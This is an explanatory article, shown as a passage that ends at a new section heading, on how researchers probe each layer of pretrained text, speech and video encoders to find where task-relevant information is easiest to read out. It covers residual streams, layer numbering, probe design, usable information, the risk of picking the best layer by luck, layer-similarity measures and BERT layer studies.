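# Which layers of pretrained text, audio and video models hold task-relevant information

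## Encoders, layers and frozen features

A pretrained network is a neural network whose weights have already been fitted to a large body of data. It turns a sentence, a recording or a video clip into vectors (lists of numbers), which a much smaller program can use to sort reviews by sentiment, recognise a speaker or name the action in a clip. A network used this way is called an encoder. Some encoders are built only to produce vectors, but a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is also an encoder when someone uses its internal vectors and ignores the text it writes.

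Most current encoders are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of similar stages called blocks. The base version of BERT, a text encoder Google released in 2018, has 12 blocks. Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 Google model that also takes video, has 42. Each block outputs a full set of vectors, so a 42-block network produces 42 representations of the same input, and anyone who builds on it has to choose one or combine several. People have usually chosen the last one, though it is often not the best.

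### From input to tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token, and its designers choose what unit of the input counts as a token. For text, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, each with a learned vector. It adds two more vectors to this one, one for the token's position and one for which of two sentences the token belongs to, and passes the sum to the first block.

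Speech has no list of units like a text model's vocabulary. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recording is a continuous signal, with thousands of measurements a second and no marks where one unit stops and the next begins. Speech models commonly divide it into equal stretches of time instead. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) takes sound at 16,000 measurements a second and runs it through seven convolutional layers, which are sets of small filters that slide along the signal. These layers shorten the sequence by a factor of 320, leaving one vector for every 20 milliseconds. BERT's maximum input of 512 tokens usually covers a paragraph, while 512 HuBERT vectors cover about ten seconds of sound.

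Video encoders divide a clip in both space and time. In VideoMAE (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022), each token covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels across two frames. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels becomes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens, many of which are nearly the same because neighbouring frames look much alike.

A task such as naming the action in a clip needs one vector, however many tokens there are. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one, usually by averaging them.

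### Blocks and the residual stream

Once the tokens are in place, the three kinds of input go through much the same machinery. A block has two parts. Attention lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the original input vector plus everything that the blocks so far have added. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), slightly simplified, the stream after block 6 is

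*h*(6) = *h*(5) + attention update(6) + feed-forward update(6),

where the feed-forward part reads the stream after attention has already written to it. Elhage and colleagues had language models in mind, but *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses the same additive form for transformers that process images. The equation is exact, up to scaling, for networks that normalise the vector before each part reads it. BERT follows the older design and rescales the stream after each addition, so its stream is a sum that keeps getting renormalised.

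Layer 6 refers to the vectors that leave the sixth block. Vectors have the same length at every layer (768 numbers per token in the base versions of both BERT and HuBERT), which makes it easy to run one test at every depth and compare the results. Because each block adds its output to the vectors it receives, information from an early block can survive to the top, though Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part) remove information that earlier layers added.

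A model's "output" can mean either its final-layer representation, which is the residual stream after the last block, or its model-default output, which is the embedding the model is shipped to give after any further normalisation, pooling and projection. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, represents a caption by taking the top layer's vector at the end-of-text token, normalising it, and multiplying it by a learned matrix that maps it into a space shared with images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). BERT's default for classification is the final vector of a special token at the start of the input. Its makers warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without further training on a task.

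*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video and multimodal models on three video tasks. For two of the models, X-CLIP and LCO-Embedding-Omni, the default output scored higher on all three tasks than the averaged vectors from any single layer. A finding that the last layer of such a model does badly may therefore apply to its residual stream but not to the embedding that users receive.

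### Counting layers

Networks differ in length, so a layer number alone is a poor guide to how much of the network the input has passed through. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of blocks, gives layer positions on a common scale. The table gives the relative depth of layer 6 in several encoders, with block counts from Devlin and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues, and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues.

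| Encoder | Input | Blocks | Relative depth of layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | text | 12 | 0.50 |
| BERT Large | text | 24 | 0.25 |
| HuBERT Base | speech | 12 | 0.50 |
| HuBERT X-Large | speech | 48 | 0.13 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | video | 24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | text, video | 28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | video | 42 | 0.14 |

Relative depth matches layers only by position. The number of blocks is a design choice, and the halfway point of a 12-block network may not perform the same function as the halfway point of a 42-block one.

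Papers also differ on whether they number layers from 0 or 1. A 12-block network has 13 states if the input to the first block is included. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* numbers its blocks from 1, so state 6 is the output of block 6. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) numbers its blocks from 0. There, state 6 is still the stream after six blocks, but attention update 6 belongs to the seventh block. Sometimes readers can only infer the numbering from context. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes layers 11, 10 and 9 of MAE, an image encoder, as final layers, which fits a 12-block network counted from 0. A reader counting from 1 would take layer 11 for the second-to-last.

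"Layer 0" needs particular care in speech models because it involves more processing than in text models, where it is little more than a table look-up. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) uses the term for the output of the convolutional layers in HuBERT and two similar speech encoders. Those layers have already applied learned filters to the signal, so their output closely resembles a standard spectral description of sound. Miscounting by one layer is an error of 8 per cent of the depth in a 12-block network, and of 25 per cent in PE-AV, an audio-video model with only four video blocks.

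### Pretraining objectives

The information each layer holds depends partly on the pretraining objective, the task used to train the model's weights. Six kinds of objective come up repeatedly.

In masked prediction, the training procedure hides parts of the input and the network fills them in. BERT predicts a hidden 15 per cent of its tokens from the words on both sides. HuBERT hides stretches of speech. Because speech has no ready-made vocabulary, HuBERT sorts short frames of sound into 100 clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. VideoMAE hides 90 to 95 per cent of its cubes of video and reconstructs their pixels. It hides so many because the network could otherwise too easily copy a hidden cube from the next frame.

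Llama, Meta's family of language models, and most chatbots are trained to predict the next token. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it. After the last block, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, a step that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls unembedding.

CLIP is trained by contrastive matching. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions, pulls the vectors of each true pair together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. A batch of 32,768 true pairs gives more than a billion mismatched ones.

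Self-distillation needs no labels or pairs. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, an image encoder trained this way. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output for the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

Like VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 hides parts of a video, but instead of predicting their pixels, it predicts the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for them. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

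The last kind is supervised transcription. OpenAI's Whisper was trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Its encoder turns sound into vectors, and a second network, the decoder, generates the text from them.

Some of these objectives require extra modules that are discarded after pretraining, which changes what "last layer" means. In BERT and Llama, little more than a projection onto the vocabulary follows the last block. In VideoMAE, a separate four-block decoder follows the encoder and predicts the pixels, while V-JEPA 2 has a separate predictor network after its encoder. Such a module can take over some of the processing specific to the pretraining task. Its size also affects the encoder. When Tong and colleagues enlarged VideoMAE's decoder from one block to four, the encoder's accuracy on a motion-recognition benchmark after fine-tuning rose from 68.5 to 69.6 per cent. With eight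 blocks, it was 69.3 per cent.

### Frozen features and the last layer

There are two ways to use a pretrained network for a new task. Fine-tuning continues the training and updates the network's weights. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed, read out vectors from the network and train a small model on them. These vectors are called frozen features.

Frozen features are appealing largely because they save computation. The pretrained network processes each example only once, and the stored vectors can then be reused in any number of quick experiments. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 images a second through one network but read its stored features from disk at 6,000 a second. Frozen features also let people who can't train a large network use one. *Facilitated machine learning for image-based fruit quality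 assessment* (2022), for example, used DINO encoders without retraining them. The loss in quality can be small. On a test of finding names in text, Devlin and colleagues scored 96.1 with their best method for using frozen BERT features and 96.4 by fine-tuning the same network. Freezing is also nearly necessary for researchers who want to know what a network learned in pretraining, since fine-tuning would mix in what it learned afterwards.

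Researchers have usually read features from the last layer, because the training objective acts on it most directly and the software returns it by default. Benchmarks have reinforced this habit. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues note that MVEB, a large test suite for video embeddings, scores each model on its default output without tuning the choice of layer.

Early evidence also seemed to support the habit. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on the features at each depth of image-recognition networks and measured how well it identified the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first residual addition, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77,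 where the network shrinks the image. Inception v3 showed the same steady improvement.

A later stage of a network cannot contain more information about the input than the stage it was computed from. In a transformer, this limit applies to all the tokens together, since a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens through attention. According to Alain and Bengio, the network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The training loss requires linear separability only at the last layer, and any that appears earlier is a by-product.

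That explanation also limits the finding. The probes in these experiments predicted the same classes that the networks were trained to predict, so the features naturally became better for that purpose towards the output. If the probe has a different task, nothing in the training pushes the last layer to suit it. Mohamed and colleagues give an example from speech, where recognising words requires features that ignore who is talking, and recognising speakers requires features that ignore what they say. A training objective that favours one of these tasks does nothing to keep information for the other easy to read in the last layers. Alain and Bengio cite earlier work in which the first layers of image networks were general and the last ones specific to the training data.

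Developers of encoders noticed early that the last layer was not always the best one to use. When Devlin and colleagues tested single layers of frozen BERT on named entity recognition, the last layer scored 94.9 and the second-to-last 95.6. To get better clusters for HuBERT's second round of training, Hsu and colleagues used features from layer 6 of the 12-layer first-round model. For their larger models, they used layer 9 of the second-round model. Mohamed and colleagues wrote in their 2022 review that hidden layers of speech models often suit a new task better than the output does.

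## How a layer is probed, and what the score measures

People now routinely apply the method Alain and Bengio used on image networks, called a layer sweep, to text, speech and video encoders. It involves half a dozen choices, some of which can change which layer scores highest.

### The sweep, step by step

The procedure here follows *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), which probes encoders that take brain recordings, but it does not depend on the type of input. The paper keeps the probe's settings fixed, whereas step 4 below tunes them. The sweep starts from labelled examples, such as speech clips tagged with emotions, in separate training, validation and test sets.

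1. Run the frozen network on every example and store the vectors that leave each block.
2. Pool each example's token vectors into one vector per layer.
3. Standardise each component of the vectors: subtract its training-set mean and divide by its training-set standard deviation.
4. At each layer, fit a probe to the training set under several settings and keep the setting that scores best on the validation set.
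5. Score the probes on the test set and plot the scores against depth. This curve is the layer profile.

Pooling before storing saves a lot of disk space. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,902 clips of acted Italian speech, 7.3 hours in all. HuBERT Large produces 25 states for each frame of audio, counting the input to the first block, and each state has 1,024 numbers. At 50 frames a second and four bytes a number, storing every frame of every state would take about 135 GB, while storing one average per clip and state would take 0.7 GB.

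The score also depends on how the data is split. Giordano and colleagues put each speaker in only one of the three sets, because a probe trained on a speaker's recordings can score well by recognising the voice. Text needs the same precaution. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, and put no word in both the training and test data.

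The simplest probe to write down is ridge regression, whose weights come from one formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds one layer's stored vectors, with a row for each of the n training examples and a column for each of the d components. Y has a row for each example and a column for each class, with a 1 under the correct class and 0 elsewhere. XᵀX records how the components vary together, and XᵀY records how each component varies with each class. I is the identity matrix. The result, W, has d rows and a column for each class. Multiplying a new example's vector by W gives a score for each class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. If the columns of X and Y all have mean zero, the probe needs no constant term.

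λ is a positive number that penalises large weights. Formally, W minimises the squared error ‖XW − Y‖² plus λ‖W‖². With fewer examples than components, XᵀX has no inverse, so the formula would fail without λ. Even with enough examples, a probe with no penalty tends to fit noise. The penalty treats all components alike, which is why step 3 puts them on one scale. The best λ can differ from layer to layer, and a single value for the whole network could favour some depths over others. Jeon and colleagues used logistic regression instead. It has weights of the same shape, but the computer has to find them by repeated small adjustments.

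A flat profile can mean either that depth makes no difference or that the task is too easy to show one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports a clear case of the latter, using probes trained to detect biased text from every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT Base. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC was about 1 at every depth on an easy dataset, but on a harder mixture the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points. The number of depths probed also limits what a profile can show. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 depths in each model, so they could place a rise or a peak only to within about 0.08 of relative depth.

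### How scores rise when information cannot

The rule that a later stage cannot contain more information than the one before it is a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the label, H₆ stands for all the vectors that leave layer 6, and H₇ for all those that leave layer 7, it reads

I(Y; H₇) ≤ I(Y; H₆),

where I(Y; H) is the mutual information: how many bits of uncertainty about the label disappear once H is known. Yet in ResNet-50 the probes improved with depth.

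Mutual information is a poor way to compare layers because it doesn't measure how hard the label is to extract. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if every step of a network is reversible, any two layers share exactly as much information as the input contains. The measure would then be the same at every depth, even if the label became much easier to extract.

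Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put that work into the definition. They first fix a predictive family V, the set of predictors an observer may use, and then define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label y after receiving x, and ∅ means that it receives nothing. Usable information is therefore the drop in the best achievable loss when the predictor receives X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the total variance of Y. The probe score at layer k in effect estimates I_V(H_k → Y), where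 V is the set of linear classifiers, and this is what "accessible information" means here.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow when a computer processes the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information in Shannon's sense, since unlimited computation could turn either into the other. But a language-processing program can predict a good deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted message, so decryption raises the usable information.

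The exclusive-or problem (XOR) is an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The next layer holds both numbers and their product.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ (added by the next layer) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

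The four inputs are the corners of a square in the plane, with equal labels at opposite corners. Both pairs of opposite corners have the same midpoint, the centre of the square. A line separating the 1s from the 0s would need the centre to lie on both sides, so no line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. If the product x₁x₂ is added as a feature, a linear probe can classify all four correctly, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals the label for every input.

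The new layer contains nothing that was not already in x₁ and x₂. Mutual information with the label is 1 bit at both layers. Usable information for a linear classifier goes from 0 bits to 1. (It starts at 0, although a line can get three points right, because such a line is confidently wrong about the fourth. The lowest loss comes from giving every point a probability of one half.)

If a third layer then overwrote the product but kept x₁ and x₂, the label would still be fully present, but a linear probe would fail again. Total information cannot increase with depth, but accessible information can rise, peak and fall, so the inequality does not rule out a best layer in the middle of a network.

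### What the probe adds

A probe that could multiply x₁ by x₂ itself would score perfectly at both layers, and the profile would be flat. The shape of a profile therefore depends on the probe as well as on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe the extreme case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from a layer that has lost no information about the input.

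To address this, they measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They probed ELMo, an older language model built from two recurrent layers, on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No rule of grammar links the words to these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

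| Probe and layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the one with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the larger probe also learned nearly all of the nonsense tags, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang raised its selectivity to 16.6 by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

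The comparison between layers matters more for a sweep. Layer 1 beats layer 2 by 0.6 points in accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use that as a shortcut to the tag. Layer 1 is the better choice for someone who only wants good tags, but its 0.6-point lead doesn't show where the network represents grammar.

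Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes it compared, although other tests in the paper pointed the other way. The paper's explanation is that Hewitt and Liang attributed success on a random task to the probe because they assumed the representation could not encode such a task. That assumption may be false, in which case the control score partly measures the network. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are hard to apply to whole sentences. It also reviews an opposing position, from Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That is reasonable if the question is about total information, but by the data processing inequality,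 total information cannot increase from one layer to the next, so comparing layers this way would never favour a later one.

Researchers still use the idea, adapting the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

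Another baseline is the same network with random, untrained weights, which shows how much of a probe's score comes from the network's design rather than its training. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent on the random features. Jeon and colleagues probed an encoder on telling imagined hand movements apart, and its score peaked strongly in the early layers, at 0.202 AUC above the output. The same encoder with untrained weights had nearly the same curve. The peak came from the design of the network's first stage and had little to do with pretraining.

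The other baseline is a predictor that gets only simple facts about the input. When a sentence contained a word but no question about it, Acharya and colleagues could apparently decode the word's last letter at the end of the sentence, compared with always guessing the most common answer. The effect vanished when the comparison was with a predictor given only the word's length and its set of letters.

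### Pooling and attentive probes

Averaging is one way to combine the tokens, and it loses information. If the object that matters occupies ten of VideoMAE's 1,568 tokens, it contributes less than 1 per cent of the average. Averaging dilutes brief sounds in speech in the same way. *SITA* (2026), a speech encoder for tonal languages with little training data, was tested on matching the same word spoken by women and by men. Taking each component's maximum over time instead of its mean raised the share of correct first matches from 0.57 to 0.63 in one direction and from 0.50 to 0.59 in the other.

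An attentive probe learns which tokens to use. For token vectors x₁ to x_N, it computes

y = Σᵢ aᵢ (W_V xᵢ), with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · W_K xᵢ),

where the weights aᵢ add up to 1, q is a learned query vector, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. A linear classifier then reads y. Most versions run several such units side by side, each with its own query. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares a dozen variants on image encoders and explains when they matter. DINO and similar models are trained to produce one good vector for the whole picture, and a linear probe does them justice. Models trained to fill in hidden patches have no such vector, and a linear probe can understate them badly. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) reports the same for sound: probes on averaged features did poorly with frozen masked autoencoders,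 and attentive ones did much better.

The drawback of an attentive probe is its added capacity. In the bird-sound study it had 2.1 million trainable weights, compared with about 21,000 for the linear probe. The probe that accompanied V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2, also adds a small feed-forward network after the attention, which makes it equivalent to one more transformer block. A sweep with such a probe measures how useful each layer's output is to one further block, so the best layer may differ from the one a linear probe would find. *Attention, Please!* proposes a smaller design that drops W_K and learns the queries directly, and finds it at least as accurate.

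Attention pooling does not always score higher than averaging. *WildFin* (2026), a dataset of fish behaviour on video, found attention better for nearly every encoder, but averaging was much better for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. The proposed reason is that V-JEPA's training spreads information across many tokens. This is hard to reconcile with *Attention, Please!*, which gives spread-out information as the reason attentive probes help. Jeon and colleagues also found attention worse than averaging, by 0.007 to 0.069, in all six comparisons they ran. The number of labelled examples may matter as much as how the information is spread across tokens, since attention can add millions of weights, which easily overfit when examples are few.

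### Decodable and used

A high probe score shows that a property can be read from a layer, but not that the network uses the property. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. The probe and the network are trained separately and for different purposes, so the probe may rely on information that the network doesn't use.

He reviews several experiments that test the link by changing the network's vectors. Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions those probes used, and repeated this until the property was hard to decode. They then measured how much worse the network had become at predicting words, its original task. Removing a property that had been easy to decode did not always make the network much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues found more support for the link. They used a probe for singular or plural to adjust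 a language model's states, and the model became better at matching verbs to subjects. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property took the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still decode it.

Whether the network uses the information in a layer hardly matters to someone who wants features for a new task. A layer that makes speaker identity easy to read is useful for recognising speakers, even if the network never uses identity. But a layer profile alone cannot support claims about what a layer does, such as "the network parses syntax at layer 6".

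### Picking the best layer by luck

A sweep produces one score per layer, and reporting only the highest can make one layer look better than the others by chance. Suppose a network has 12 equally good layers, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent. On a test set of 900 examples, each measured score has a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the 12 errors were independent, the largest would average about +1.6 points and the last layer's would average zero, so the "best" layer would appear to beat the last by about 1.6 points on average. With 24 layers the expected gap would be about 1.9 points.

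In practice, errors are far from independent across layers, because every layer is tested on the same examples and neighbouring layers differ by only one block's update. If the probe on layer 8 misclassifies a clip, the probe on layer 9 usually will too. If each pair of layers has error correlation ρ, the gap due to chance is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the 1.6 points become about 0.5, which still matters because many reported gains in this literature are about a point.

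Choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it once on test data avoids inflating the score. Jeon and colleagues compared this with choosing the layer on test data in 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights. Choosing on test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of the 36, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output when they picked it on test data but fell clearly below it when they picked it on validation data. In 11, an intermediate layer still had a real advantage when they picked it on validation data.

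That 0.034 is partly luck, but it also includes cases in which a bad layer was chosen on validation data. For one model on an Alzheimer's dataset, the best test layer scored only 0.006 above the output, while the layer chosen on validation scored 0.139 below it. The small size of the datasets probably explains some of this. In another of them, the validation recordings came from two people and the test recordings from two others. Acharya and colleagues, whose folds all came from one pool of words, found a difference of only 0.001 to 0.019 per task.

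Choosing the layer on validation data also shows how uncertain the choice is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire choice of layer inside the training part of each split. Over 50 splits of 444 programming tasks, layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, with other layers chosen in the remaining 21, so layer 30 was not clearly the best. Some studies still choose the layer on test data and acknowledge it, as Giordano and colleagues did when they called their best scores optimistic.

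### Comparing layers without a classifier

Some methods compare two layers directly, without labels or a probe. For n inputs, they collect the vectors from one layer in a table X and those from another in a table Y, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from every column. Comparing the tables column by column is not useful, because the layers may have different numbers of components, and component 5 of one has no particular relation to component 5 of the other.

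Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller table has no directions left. The average of these correlations is the similarity score. Applying any reversible linear map to either layer leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. A layer with 1,024 components therefore needs well over 1,024 inputs. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which the vectors vary least. CCA can also compare a layer with something outside the network, such as a standard description of sound, and speech researchers often use it this way.

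Centred kernel alignment (CKA) goes by way of the inputs. For each layer it builds an n × n table of how similar every pair of inputs is, and then measures how well the two tables agree. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations and overall scale but, unlike CCA, gives more weight to directions with large variance.

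Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a small image network, each trained from different random starting weights. A good measure should rate each layer of one copy as most similar to the layer at the same position in another copy. CKA did this for 99.3 per cent of layers, CCA's mean correlation for 1.4 per cent, and the best version of SVCCA for 15.1 per cent. On transformers, where all layers have the same width, the gap closed and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

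Such results usually appear as a heat map, with the layers of one network along each axis and a colour for each pair's score. The diagonal is always 1, because each layer matches itself. A bright square along the diagonal marks a run of layers that hardly change the representation, and a dark boundary between two squares marks a place where it changes quickly. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper than the original, more than half of its layers looked nearly identical to the last one, and linear probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up. In ResNets they found a chequered grid, because vectors taken after each addition to the residual stream resemble one another and those taken inside a block do not. The scores can therefore depend as much on where in a block the vectors are taken as on which block they come from.

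Layers with high CKA similarity can still differ in how useful they are for a task. Suppose each layer has two uncorrelated components. One has variance 100 and is the same in both layers. The other has variance 1 and encodes the label in the first layer but is noise in the second. CKA between the layers is 0.9999, while CCA is 0.5 because it weights both components equally. A linear probe would predict the label perfectly from the first layer but no better than chance from the second.

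## Text models: syntax, meaning and the advantage of middle layers

Researchers first tested each of BERT's layers to find out where it represents grammar and where it represents meaning. Large tests of which layer to use for features came several years later, mostly on bigger language models.

### The order of tasks in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, programs that analysed text usually worked in stages. They labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They froze BERT Large, which has 24 blocks, and trained classifiers for eight labelling tasks. Each classifier received only the vectors of the words it had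 to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

Information about a phrase may lie in several layers at once, so they did not probe each layer alone. Their classifier reads a weighted sum of all 25 states, from the input vectors (layer 0) to the output of the last block:

h = γ · Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

The weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1, and γ is a single scaling factor. Training adjusts them together with the classifier, so a layer with a large weight is presumably useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

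centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

A task with half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 14 has its centre at 12.

The weights come from the training data alone, so Tenney and colleagues added a measure that uses held-out scores. They trained a series of classifiers, giving the first only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Δ(ℓ) is the rise in score when layer ℓ joins the mix, and

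expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

where both sums start at layer 1. This is roughly the depth at which the classifier first gets an example right, leaving out the examples that need no context.

Both measures gave nearly the classical order of parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. Names fit this order less well because the classifier labeled many of them correctly at layer 1 but others only at much higher layers. BERT Base, with half as many blocks, showed the same general order at about the same relative depths.

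The measures put the tasks in the same order but at different layers. For many tasks, most of the gain in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since simple statistics are enough for most examples and only the hard ones need deeper layers. In one of their datasets, 89 per cent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

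The centre of gravity also doesn't show how widely a task's weights are spread across layers. It is layer 12 both when all 25 states have equal weight and when layer 12 has all the weight. The weights for grammar were concentrated in a few layers, but those for two of the semantic tasks were nearly equal throughout, so their centres fell near the middle because the classifiers drew on the whole network.

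Individual sentences often break the order. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that got smoked. The classical order puts that step, semantic role labelling, after the labelling of names.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined these results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found no conclusive support for a separation of tasks by layer. Their probe also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and they reported regularities stronger than the ordering by depth. However, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) recovered the pattern from the probing studies without an added classifier in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*. They examined BERT's predictions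 for masked words at each layer. The order is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the probes, but it is only an average tendency and offers little guidance for choosing a single layer.

### Which layers transfer

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, came closer to that practical question. They trained linear probes on every layer of six encoders for seventeen tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to spotting grammatical errors. The encoders were three versions of ELMo (two recurrent and one transformer), two sizes of BERT, and OpenAI's first GPT model.

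The first layer was consistently the best in the recurrent networks, while the best layer in the transformers changed from task to task and was usually near the middle.

Their explanation, still the usual one, is that a vector has a fixed size, so a layer that specialises in the pretraining task has less room for other information. To test this, they retrained the output classifier that predicts the next and previous words on each layer of the ELMo models. In the recurrent models, each layer predicted words better than the one below it, or about as well. In the transformer version, the top layer predicted words best, with no steady trend below it. Across all three models, the layers that predicted words better tended to do worse on the seventeen tasks.

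A second experiment fits the same account, that the features easy to read from a network depend on what it was trained to produce. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one network on the same small dataset, each for a different task. Training to predict words gave the best features on average, but for any single target task, training on a closely related task did better.

The performance gaps between layers in this period were modest. ELMo's first layer averaged 79.1 over the target tasks and its second averaged 77.7. The gap Devlin and colleagues found between BERT's last two layers was even smaller.

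### Every layer on 32 embedding tasks

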